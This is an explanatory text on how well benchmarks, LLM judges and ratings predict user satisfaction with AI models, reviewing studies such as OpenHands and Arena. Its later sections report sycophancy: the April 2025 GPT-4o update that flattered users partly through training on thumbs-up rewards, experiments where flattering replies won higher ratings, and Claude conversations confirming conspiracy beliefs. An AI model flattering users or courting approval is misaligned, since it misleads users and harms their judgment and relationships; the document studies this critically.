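Cumlin reports an automated quality score for speech recordings that had a correlation of 0.87 with listeners' ratings over a whole dataset, where the limit was 0.95. Among clean recordings, which presumably varied less in quality, the correlation was 0.62 and the limit was 0.82. For recordings with bursts of distortion, the figures were 0.39 and 0.70. Less reliable ratings explain part of each drop. The rest could occur even if the score's errors were no bigger on those recordings, because errors of the same size lower the correlation more when quality varies less.

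### When disagreement flatters a judge

Researchers often defend an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. That can be misleading if people agree very little. If two users give opposite verdicts on each of 100 answers, their agreement is 0%. A judge that flips a coin would agree with each of them about 50% of the time, so it would score better than a person by this standard.

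Elangovan and colleagues found a less extreme version in MNLI, a dataset in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works with more than two raters. Overall, alpha was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between Claude 3 Sonnet and the majority label, so the judge looked as good as a person.

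| Sentence pairs | Agreement between people | Agreement between judge and majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy labels make a judge falsely appear to match the human majority. The contrast in the table exaggerates this a little, because agreement between people has to be 1.00 on pairs selected for unanimity, and any judge that made a mistake would fall short of it. The judge's disagreement with all five people on 11% of those pairs is stronger evidence. These disagreements are probably real errors, and the overall comparison did not reveal them.

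Disagreement among raters can also make a good automated judge look worse. Elangovan and colleagues had Mistral Large 2 rate the relevance of the news summaries that Narayanan used. Its rank correlation with the experts' median rating was 0.54 overall, 0.71 on the summaries where all three experts agreed, and 0.42 on those where they agreed least. The overall figure therefore understates how well the judge did on the clear cases. Some of the difference may arise because raters agree more often about very good and very bad answers, and a wider range of quality tends to raise the correlation.

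Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for items on which human raters agree more and less, and plotting the judge's ratings beside people's. In their plot of coherence ratings, Mistral Large 2 never gave a 1 and almost never a 5, while the experts' median was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries, a difference no correlation coefficient would have shown. Satisfaction ratings usually come from only one rater per conversation, so a developer who wants to separate results by rater agreement has to get a sample of the conversations rated again.

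### Combining a few ratings with many judge scores

The method that Chen and colleagues used to fill in missing ratings is called prediction-powered inference (PPI). It also works with an LLM judge's scores:

estimate = average rating + *λ* × (judge's average on unrated conversations − judge's average on rated ones).

The weight *λ* (lambda) controls how much the judge's scores affect the estimate. Suppose 200 users rate their conversations and the average rating is 4.0. The judge's scores average 4.4 on those conversations and 4.3 on 4,000 that nobody rated. With full weight, *λ* = 1, the estimate is 4.0 + (4.3 − 4.4) = 3.9.

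The judge's scores were 0.4 too high on the conversations where the developer can check them, so they were probably also 0.4 too high on the others. Subtracting 0.4 from 4.3 gives a corrected score of 3.9. The developer can make this correction without knowing why the judge's scores are too high.

With *λ* = 0, the judge has no influence and the estimate is the ordinary average, 4.0. The best weight depends on how well the judge predicts ratings:

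*λ* = covariance of ratings and judge scores / (variance of judge scores × (1 + rated / unrated)).

If the standard deviation is 1.2 for the ratings and 0.8 for the judge's scores, and their correlation is 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.48. The weight is then 0.48 / (0.8² × 1.05) = 0.71, and the estimate becomes 3.93.

#### Rated and unrated conversations must be alike

All this assumes that the rated conversations are a random sample. With full weight, the estimate is right on average if the judge's average error is the same on rated and unrated conversations. With a lower weight, the ratings also have to be representative.

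Suppose some users get a fluent but useless answer and leave without rating it. Because the judge gives fluent answers higher scores, its scores might be 0.8 too high on the unrated conversations instead of 0.4. The true average for those conversations would then be 3.5, but the developer would report 3.9 with a misleadingly narrow interval.

Comparing the judge's average scores for rated and unrated conversations is a partial check on whether the rated ones are representative. A gap of 0.1 between 200 rated conversations and 4,000 unrated ones could easily be chance if the rated ones were drawn at random. If users chose whether to rate, the gap may mean that different kinds of conversation get ratings. But the absence of a gap proves little, because the two groups may differ in ways that don't affect the judge's scores. A random sample with a high response rate is better protection against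 unrepresentative ratings.

#### How much the judge adds

Arawjo gives a formula for how many ratings the combined data are worth:

effective ratings = rated / (1 − *r*² × (1 − rated / total)),

where *r* is the correlation between the judge's scores and the ratings. The table applies it to 200 rated conversations out of 4,200.

| Correlation between judge and ratings | Effective number of ratings | Confidence interval narrower by |
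|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 217 | 4% |
| 0.42 | 240 | 9% |
| 0.63 | 322 | 21% |
| 0.82 | 556 | 40% |

By Arawjo's rule of thumb, a judge is worth using when *r*² is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and not worth using when *r*² is below 0.2 (about 0.45). The evaluators used to predict individual users' satisfaction with URS conversations, newer chats and coding sessions had correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 at best, all below the lower threshold. In most cases, a developer would do better to collect another 50 ratings.

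The table also casts doubt on the 40% narrowing that Chen and colleagues reported. Their study had about 20 unrated sessions for each rated one, as in this example, and their best predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with users' ratings. A correlation of that size should have narrowed the intervals by about 4%. A prediction model can look much more accurate than it is when tested on the ratings it learned from, which would make the intervals too narrow. Arawjo warns developers to tune a judge on separate data for this reason, and counts even informal changes to the judge's instructions as tuning.

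#### Why a good judge still needs correcting

In Arawjo's simulations, skipping the correction often did the most harm when the judge agreed closely with people. For five-point ratings, the risk of finding a nonexistent difference between two conditions was highest when standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers call "almost perfect". A likely reason is that the same bias is easier to mistake for a real difference when the judge's scores contain less noise.

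Arawjo illustrates the problem with simulated data. A developer adds style rules to an assistant's instructions and has a judge score 60 pairs of answers, with each answer marked out of 25. The scores show no real difference, with the new version 0.08 points lower. The judge's agreement with human ratings is 0.83, but its scores are biased towards long answers, and the style rules make answers shorter. After correction with 15 human ratings per version, the new version is ahead by 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The true gain in the simulation was 1.5 points.

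Arawjo sets 15 ratings per version as the minimum and recommends at least 30. When both versions answer the same requests, people should rate both answers to each sampled request.

### What a report should state

A reader can judge a claim that scores agree with satisfaction if the report includes:

- what each data point is, how many there are, and how many ratings and users are behind each one
- how the developer chose the conversations, and what share of users responded
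- which correlation the developer used, and its confidence interval, including whether the interval allows for different users, different models or different intents
- the average and spread of both measures, and every pair of values if there are only six or ten
- how reliable the ratings and the judge's scores are, how the developer measured this, and the correlation before any correction for noise
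- the correlation that a trivial alternative achieves, such as answer length or a label for subjective intents
- separate results for the strongest models, and for answers that people agreed and disagreed about
- the judge's exact version and instructions, and whether anyone adjusted them after seeing the ratings
- for prediction-powered inference, the numbers of rated and unrated conversations, the judge's squared correlation with the ratings, the weight, and the estimate from the ratings alone.

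## What comparisons between models have found

Long before chat assistants existed, search engine researchers were asking whether automated scores predict users' experience. They score an engine by running it on fixed queries and checking which returned documents are relevant, usually giving more credit to relevant documents near the top. A developer who picks the higher-scoring engine assumes users will be better off with it.

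### The search engine studies

*Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (Hersh, Turpin and colleagues, 2000) compared an older method of ranking documents with a newer one that had scored 81% higher on earlier queries. Twenty-four librarians and graduate students each researched six questions, three with each method. One task was to find as many countries as possible that import Cuban sugar. The documents they saved covered 39% of the correct answers with the newer method and 33% with the older one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.226).

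The study concludes that automated tests and user tests don't give the same results. But the newer method's overall gains on these six questions were almost identical, with an automated score 17.6% higher and users finding 18.2% more answers. The results for individual questions give better reason to doubt that the two measures agree. The users' whole gain came from the question about Cuban sugar. On a question about declining birth rates, the automated score more than quadrupled and users did no better. Six questions are too few to show whether the measures agree.

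Turpin and Scholer (2006), in *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks*, varied the quality of search results, with average scores from 55% to 95%. Better results didn't significantly reduce the time people took to find one relevant document, and only weakly increased the number they found in five minutes.

Neither study used satisfaction as its main outcome. In *The Relationship between IR Effectiveness Measures and User Satisfaction* (Al-Maskari, Sanderson and Clough, 2007), 26 people searched Google, rated the relevance of the first ten results from 0 to 2, and rated their satisfaction with the results' accuracy, coverage and order. The sum of the relevance ratings had correlations of 0.60 to 0.79 with the three satisfaction ratings, while NDCG, a more sophisticated score, had correlations of only 0.10 to 0.26.

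NDCG weights relevant results near the top more heavily, then divides by the score the same results would get in the best possible order. Three highly relevant pages (2, 2, 2) and three marginal ones (1, 1, 1) therefore both get a perfect NDCG, although their sums are 6 and 3, so the division removes a difference in quality that users care about. The fixed reference score in URS causes a similar problem in comparisons between intents. The high correlations for the sum also call for some caution, because the same people rated both relevance and satisfaction.

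Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010), in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, showed 296 online workers pairs of result lists side by side. The workers preferred the list with the higher NDCG in 65% of comparisons and the other list in 27%, with the rest tied. They preferred the higher-scoring list in 72% of comparisons when one list had no relevant results, and in 58% when both had at least one.

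These studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. Sanderson and colleagues point out that people with a poor search engine can search again or make do with what they find, so their success may hardly change. When people see two lists of results together, they don't need to compensate and can just pick the better one. But Sanderson and colleagues warn that this preference doesn't show that people would be more satisfied or more successful with the engine they picked.

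Chat users can compensate in the same way, by rephrasing a request or correcting the model. A gap in benchmark scores may therefore be clear in preference votes but make little difference to whether users finish their work.

### Predicting annotators' preferences from standard benchmarks

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable result for ordinary benchmarks. The researchers scored four of Meta's Llama 2 Chat models on 160 benchmarks, including exam questions, maths problems and reading comprehension. Then 2,104 paid annotators compared each model's answers with GPT-3.5's on a seven-point scale, across 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations.

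Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the annotators' preferences. The abstract concludes that standard benchmarks can help developers "anticipate real-world user satisfaction".

That conclusion goes well beyond the data. Each correlation has only four data points, one per model, however many annotators contributed. By the method used above for URS, a correlation of 0.90 across four models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.45 to almost 1. If 160 benchmarks each ranked four models at random, about seven would match the annotators' order perfectly.

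The models were also all versions of Llama 2, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger versions tend to do better at most things, so parameter count alone might have predicted the annotators' preferences just as well. Developers usually choose between models from different companies, and a correlation across sizes of Llama 2 is little help with that.

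One of the paper's findings is an artefact of comparing only four models. The researchers decomposed the table of correlations between benchmarks and human evaluations, found three underlying dimensions, and interpreted these as separate factors in performance. Correlations calculated from four data points can never have more than three dimensions, so the same analysis of random scores would also have found three.

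Schaeffer and colleagues then tried to predict the annotators' scores from about 150 benchmark scores per model. They fitted a formula to three of the models and used it to predict the fourth's scores. Most predictions were close, though the researchers caution against reading too much into such a small sample. Even without the formula, they could have guessed that a 34-billion-parameter model would probably score between the 13- and 70-billion-parameter ones.

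The exceptions included safety requests and attempts to provoke harmful or dishonest answers, where models with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse with annotators. The paper suggests that more capable models may be easier to talk into breaking the rules, or that the safety benchmarks aren't very good. Annotators' preferences on language help and open questions were unrelated to most benchmarks. With four models, any of these patterns could be chance, but they are a reason to check each kind of request separately.

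As in URS, the annotators judged answers to other people's requests, and the study has no satisfaction ratings from people who needed those answers.

### Agreement with Arena

Arena's rankings allow a better test because they include more models, from many companies. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compared several benchmarks with Arena's style-controlled ranking of 23 models. Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, had a Spearman correlation of 0.905 with that ranking. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.79 to 0.96, which is good evidence that Arena-Hard's scores can separate models voters like from those they don't.

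Averaging each model's rank on Arena-Hard with its rank on IFEval raised the correlation to 0.946. IFEval uses programs to check whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit. The increase is small enough to be chance, but a real increase would make sense if the programs detect broken instructions that a judge misses.

#### Benchmarks tuned to match the votes

Arena-Hard's agreement with Arena is not fully independent, because its developers took its requests from Arena conversations and used agreement with Arena's ranking as a measure of success. AlpacaEval, which also uses an LLM judge, is a similar case. In 2024 its developers added an adjustment for answer length and reported that it raised the correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. MixEval matches existing test questions to real web queries, and its developers also cited its high correlation with Arena as evidence for the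 benchmark.

A developer who tries several versions of a benchmark and keeps the one that best matches Arena will partly be matching noise in the votes. Agreement should fall when new models arrive. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* found that every benchmark of this kind correlated less with Arena than its developers had reported at release. The drop was especially large for AlpacaEval and MixEval. Overfitting is a likely cause, but perhaps not the only one, because Arena had also changed its default ranking to adjust for style.

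Such benchmarks are still useful to some developers, who want an inexpensive imitation of Arena. But once Arena's votes have shaped a benchmark, its agreement with those same votes is weak evidence that it is valid. Its developers need to test it on later models or against ratings from other users.

#### Weaker and smaller comparisons

Other LLM-judge rankings agree less with voters. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tested rankings in which the judge compared every model with a single anchor model. Across different anchors, the rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.48 with Arena's ranking, so they put about 74% of model pairs in the same order. Arena-Hard's Spearman correlation of 0.905 would typically correspond to a Kendall correlation of about 0.73, or 87% of pairs.

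The same rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from comparing every pair of models. Using an anchor therefore changed the judge's ranking only slightly, and comparing every pair probably wouldn't have brought it much closer to the voters' ranking.

Some comparisons include so few models that the correlation is weak evidence. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), which tests conversations in European languages, reports a Kendall correlation of 0.60 with Arena for five models. The two rankings agree on eight of the ten pairs of models, and a random order would do at least as well about one time in nine. The paper rightly presents the figure as descriptive.

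*DR-Arena* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.94 between an automated test of research agents and the votes in Search Arena, which compares models that search the web. The test covered only six systems, but its ranking matched the voters' except for one swapped pair of neighbours. A random ranking would come that close only once in 120 tries, so the agreement is probably not due to chance. The Pearson correlation was lower, at 0.74, so the test predicts which system voters prefer better than it predicts by how much. Two older benchmarks for research agents, which use fixed sets of tasks, had negative correlations with the votes, so a benchmark can be designed for the same kind of system and still disagree with voters.

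### Coding with OpenHands

Ratings from paid annotators and Arena's visitors don't show whether people doing their own work are more satisfied with a higher-scoring model. Chen and colleagues' study of the coding agent OpenHands comes much closer to showing this. It covered more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users, who gave star ratings in 1,747 of them. The platform randomly assigned versions of the agent to conversations.

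Two experiments changed the model, a third showed users the agent's plan, and a fourth changed how the agent managed its memory. The table gives the effects on satisfaction in percentage points, as the paper reports them, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Change | From ratings alone | With predicted ratings added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9 (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0 (2.0 to 8.1) |
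| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5 (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9 (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| Showing the plan | +5.3 (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1 (1.4 to 4.9) |
| Changing the memory setting | +3.2 (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8 (−1.6 to 13.2) |

The first column is safer to rely on, because the predictions probably make the intervals in the second too narrow. The only statistically clear result in the first column is that users were less satisfied with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4, by 7.5 points, or roughly a third of a star.

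#### The benchmarks favoured the other model

The researchers sorted the conversations by type of task and matched seven of the types with coding benchmarks. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users rated Claude higher on four of the seven task types. Those four are listed below, where a positive number means GPT-5 did better.

| Type of task | Difference in ratings | Difference in benchmark score |
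|---|---|---|
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9 | +19.0 |
| Web research | −7.8 | +14.6 |
| Fixing vaguely described problems | −6.1 | +15.8 |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6 | −0.8 |

Benchmark scores and user ratings both favoured Claude on administrative tasks and GPT-5 on three other types of task. They therefore favoured the same model on four of the seven types, about as often as expected by chance.

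These differences are much less certain than the overall difference. The paper's percentages for users' behaviour imply about 231 sessions with Claude and 133 with GPT-5 in this experiment, and the width of the interval in the first table suggests that these are the sessions users rated. If those sessions were spread evenly over the seven types of task, each type would have about 33 Claude sessions and 19 GPT-5 sessions, and the margin of error for each type would be about 16 points. The researchers' classifier could assign a session to two types, but even if it always did, the margin would be about 12 points. Only the difference for writing code from scratch is larger than that.

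#### The correlations of 0.66 and −0.18

Chen and colleagues also tested whether users' ratings rose most on the task types where the benchmark score rose most. In their table, the correlation is 0.66 for the change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 and −0.18 for the change from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5, though the text gives the second figure as −0.11. In the abstract, they call the negative correlation an "anti-correlation" and cite it as an example of the limits of benchmarks.

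Recalculating from the table's seven rows gives about 0.63 and +0.30. The first is close to the printed figure, but the second has the opposite sign, so the rows and the printed coefficient can't both be right.

The interpretation shouldn't depend on which is right. With seven data points, a correlation of 0.66 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.18 to 0.94, a correlation of −0.18 has an interval of −0.82 to 0.66, and a correlation of +0.30 has an interval of −0.59 to 0.86. All three intervals include zero, and they overlap too much for the study to show that benchmarks tracked users' ratings better in one experiment than in the other.

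The overall result is evidence against relying on these benchmarks. A developer who chose whichever of the two models won more benchmarks would have picked GPT-5, and OpenHands users would have been less satisfied.

#### Why users may have preferred Claude

The benchmarks mostly give an agent a complete description of a task and let it work alone, but OpenHands users sent the agent a median of ten messages per session. A model that is better at finishing a well-specified task can be worse at working with someone who is still deciding what they want.

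Users' behaviour fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. They sent GPT-5 an average of 13.5 messages, compared with 19.2 for Claude, and the share of sessions in which code was pushed to a repository fell from 61% to 45%. The researchers think users were giving up sooner.

Another measure favored GPT-5 instead. An LLM that read the users' messages found signs that the agent had misunderstood the user in 18% of GPT-5's sessions and 28% of Claude's. GPT-5 may have misunderstood people less often, but users who send fewer messages also have fewer chances to complain. A developer who counted complaints instead of collecting ratings could have concluded that users were happier with GPT-5.

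The result may not apply to other agents, because Chen and colleagues tested only OpenHands, whose instructions may have suited Claude better. Newer models have since replaced both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, so the finding can't be used to choose between the companies' current models.

### Ratings of whole products

Benchmark scores are also hard to compare with satisfaction surveys because developers usually run benchmarks through an API, while most users rate a chat product. The product adds its own instructions and tools, and may choose between several models. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) ran nine benchmarks both ways and compared the resulting system rankings. The average Spearman correlation was 0.52. It was 0.96 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but 0.07 for GSM8K, a set of maths problems.

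The GSM8K figure may be so low because current systems solve nearly all of those problems, so a few errors can change the systems' ranking. Even so, if a benchmark's ranking doesn't hold when the same systems answer through a chat window, it can't be expected to agree closely with the ratings of people who use that window.

In the product survey by Awan and colleagues, Claude had an average satisfaction rating of 3.80 out of 5, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek each averaged 3.78. Awan and colleagues call this "satisfaction parity" and suggest that once models are good enough, price, interface and content policy may matter more to users than further gains on benchmarks.

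That may be true, but finding no significant difference doesn't show that the products are equal. The averages come from 45 ratings of Claude, 139 of ChatGPT and 40 of DeepSeek. If we treat the ratings as independent, the 95% confidence interval for Claude's lead over ChatGPT is about −0.33 to 0.37 points. A gap as large as the one in the OpenHands study could easily exist.

Even the gap between Meta's Llama and ChatGPT wasn't statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, although Llama's average of 2.95 was more than 0.8 points lower. To test instead whether two products are rated about equally, a researcher first decides how small a difference would be unimportant, say 0.2 points, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between -0.2 and 0.2. With a standard deviation of 1 point, that requires about 190 ratings of each product,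 even if the two averages are identical.

The researchers treated the ratings as if they came from separate groups, but most respondents rated several products. Comparing each person's own ratings across products might give a more precise result from the existing data.

Overall satisfaction ratings also hid differences between uses. For technical tasks, Claude averaged 4.00 and ChatGPT 3.65. For help with communication, Claude averaged 3.37 and ChatGPT 3.78. These gaps may be partly due to chance, but a coding benchmark would be more likely to agree with the technical ratings than with the overall ones.

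A product's average rating can depend more on who rates it than on which product it is. Respondents whose first chat assistant was ChatGPT gave it an average of 4.16, while those who had started with another assistant gave it 2.82. The first group made up 72% of ChatGPT's raters. If that group had made up half, the same ratings would have averaged 3.49, and ChatGPT would have appeared to trail Claude by 0.3 points.

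The respondents were a convenience sample, recruited mainly from Reddit communities about technology and from professional networks. About 80% used AI chat every day. They may be more alert than most people to differences between models, or more used to working around a model's weaknesses. Awan and colleagues also note that average ratings on a five-point scale can end up close together when most users are fairly satisfied. They leave a direct comparison of benchmark gains with satisfaction over time to future work.

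### When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

Some users can also be worse off when a company replaces a model they liked with one that scores higher. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from the menu. Many users protested on Reddit and X, often saying that the new model felt colder, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that the company had underestimated how much some of the things people liked about GPT-4o mattered to them, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways.

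The protest is good evidence that some users strongly preferred GPT-4o, but poor evidence about the average user. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so even 100,000 people complaining would have been one user in 7,000. Overall satisfaction could have risen while those users lost something they valued. In UXBench, newer models tended to get higher predicted satisfaction, but those scores are also averages and could hide similar losses.

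The complaints don't measure only the quality of GPT-5's answers either. OpenAI had taken away a choice without warning, and Altman said a fault in the system for switching between models had made GPT-5 seem less capable on its first day. A blind trial in which the same users rated both models could have separated these causes and shown how many people preferred GPT-4o's answers, and for which kinds of request.

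## What raises satisfaction besides a better answer

People rate a model partly on what they have heard about it, so a blind trial of GPT-5 and GPT-4o would hide which one they were using. Users may also rate a model higher because it flattered them or because they wrongly believe it saved them time. The ratings will then differ from the scores of a benchmark that grades the answers correctly.

### Expectations

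Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people in the US each use one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Before starting, participants saw a page that named the model and rated its reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of participants saw an accurate page, a third saw a page for a better model from the same family (the oversold group), and the rest saw one for a worse model (the undersold group).

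Everyone then did three tasks with the model, in the same order. They tried to reproduce a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases from sets of initials, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. The best entry in each task won $10.

Before the first task, the oversold group rated the model 4.21 out of 5 on average for usefulness and ease of use, and the undersold group rated it 3.96. For intelligence, the averages were 5.46 and 4.79 out of 7. After the tasks, ratings had fallen in the oversold group and risen in the undersold group, but Morabito and colleagues report that a gap remained. They statistically tested the initial gap and the size of the changes, but not the remaining gap, so its size is uncertain. Any remaining gap is notable because the oversold group had used weaker models on average.

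The page's description of the model had no detectable effect on the quality of people's work. GPT-5 scored the submissions, and each step up in the model's real tier raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step in the description, from undersold to accurate to oversold, raised it by 0.14, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.28). A modest effect is still possible, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.4.

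Expectations did change how people worked on the initials task. The oversold group sent more and shorter messages, often just asking for another attempt. The undersold group more often built on the model's suggestions, and their final phrases were less like the model's wording.

#### What changed people's impressions

Morabito and colleagues then looked for predictors of the change in each person's ratings between the start and end of the session. The table gives standardized coefficients from separate regressions with one predictor each, so each coefficient equals a Pearson correlation.

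| Predictor | Change in rated usefulness and ease of use | Change in rated intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence in doing the tasks with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Quality of the work, as judged by GPT-5 | −0.01 | 0.11 |

They conclude that users are rating "the pitch, not the product". The contrast in the table is real but probably exaggerated. Someone whose opinion of a model rises during a session has, almost by definition, found it better than expected, so the top row partly compares two measures of the same opinion. The confidence questions also overlap with the ratings, because participants judged how well they could do each task "using the chatbot".

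The bottom row may be too low because the judge's scores were noisy. Three people scored a sample of the submissions, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.30. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of the three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.56. The judge's scores also had a correlation of 0.30 with that average, which implies a correlation of 0.30 / √0.56 = 0.40 with perfectly reliable human scores. If the true correlation between the quality of the work and the change in impressions were 0.3, we would expect a correlation of only about 0.12 when using the judge's scores. The confidence intervals for −0.01 and 0.11 both include that value. Averaging three tasks makes the scores somewhat more reliable than this, but a modest link between quality and impressions could still have gone undetected.

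Several of the effects were largest on the initials task. It was the only task where the groups clearly differed in whether the model had met their expectations, and the undersold group was the most pleasantly surprised. This may be because expectations matter more when nobody can say what a correct answer is. But the initials task also came last, so the effects may have built up during the session. Varying the task order between participants would have separated these explanations.

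#### What this means for ratings and votes

Morabito and colleagues apply their findings to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena. This goes beyond what their experiment tested, since it collected no preference votes and gave every participant a model's name. Arena hides the names until people vote, so reputation can only affect a vote if the voter recognizes a model from its writing. The findings apply more directly to surveys of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini users, who know which product they are rating.

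They also warn companies that overselling a tool may reduce satisfaction later. Their data supports this only in part. Oversold users were disappointed, but they apparently still finished with a better impression than undersold users. This suggests that overselling could raise ratings after one session, but a longer study would be needed to show whether it still works after a month.

Users' expectations can even reverse the ranking of models. In this invented example, a developer randomly assigns both the model and its description, and users rate the answers out of five.

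| | Described as the flagship | Described as the basic model |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Model B | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Users rate Model A 0.2 points higher than Model B under either description, but calling a model the flagship adds 0.4 points to its rating. If B is the famous flagship and A is a little-known newcomer, users in an ordinary survey will rate B 4.1 and A 3.9. A benchmark that ranks A first would be right, but the survey results would contradict it.

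### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Users can also prefer a worse model because it tells them what they want to hear, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

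User ratings contributed to the problem during training. In reinforcement learning, reward signals score a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, including ones to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI describes this as an early assessment and gives no figures, so we can't tell how much of the problem the ratings caused.

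Automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose the positive results over the testers' misgivings and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

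Automated scores and user ratings agreed here, which is what developers look for when they validate a benchmark, but both missed the model's sycophancy. The automated tests didn't measure it, and at least some users liked it. The thumbs-up ratings in the A/B test were also weak evidence because OpenAI had trained the model to get them. The same problem arises when developers tune a benchmark to match Arena votes and then cite the match as validation.

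However, OpenAI says user feedback was among the signals that revealed the problem within two days of the launch. It doesn't say what kind of feedback this was, but written complaints can describe a fault in a way that a count of thumbs-down ratings can't.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

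### Do people rate flattering advice more highly?

OpenAI didn't publish how much more users liked the update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of flattery in three experiments with 2,405 people.

In the most realistic experiment, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) had 800 people each recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. They randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of the model. They instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

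Participants rated the flattering version's answers 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66). They trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Afterward, they were also about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends.

A gain of 0.46 would be about 0.3 stars on a five-point scale. That is roughly the gap Chen and colleagues found between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 among OpenHands users. The tasks were very different, but the comparison suggests that a change in how much a model flatters users could hide the difference between two leading models or be mistaken for one.

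In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a single reply. The disputes came from a Reddit community whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. People again rated flattering replies higher for quality than critical ones, by 0.64 and 0.90 points. They also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had read a flattering reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

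In one of these experiments, Cheng and colleagues also tested the effect of expectations by telling some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. All the replies came from an AI, but participants rated them 0.64 points higher when they thought the author was human. Flattery influenced both groups' judgments about the dispute to a similar degree, even though one group thought less of the advice.

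#### How far the experiments go

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group. Most people dislike being told that their behaviour was morally unacceptable, so the gap in ratings may come as much from disliking criticism as from liking flattery. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral group hard to create. A tactful reply that explains the other person's side might be rated as highly as flattery. If so, a developer could reduce flattery without lowering satisfaction.

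Nobody had established that the 800 participants in the real conflicts were at fault, so some of them may have been right to feel more justified. The Reddit disputes are better evidence that flattery misleads people because it was clearer who was right, though participants only imagined themselves in them. All three experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they made up with anyone.

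Still, deployed models do flatter people in situations like these. When Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. Participants in the experiments often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair", so asking users whether an answer was biased probably wouldn't reveal the flattery.

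### Conversations that users like but may regret

Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment potential. For example, Claude confirmed a user's belief that people were conspiring against them in some conversations, and wrote every message a user sent to a romantic partner in others.

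An automated classifier searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations and found that severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe distortion of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000. Even if every user had rated their conversation, and everyone in these cases had switched from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, the share of thumbs-up would have fallen by less than 0.1 percentage points. A developer therefore could not detect a problem this rare from the average rating.

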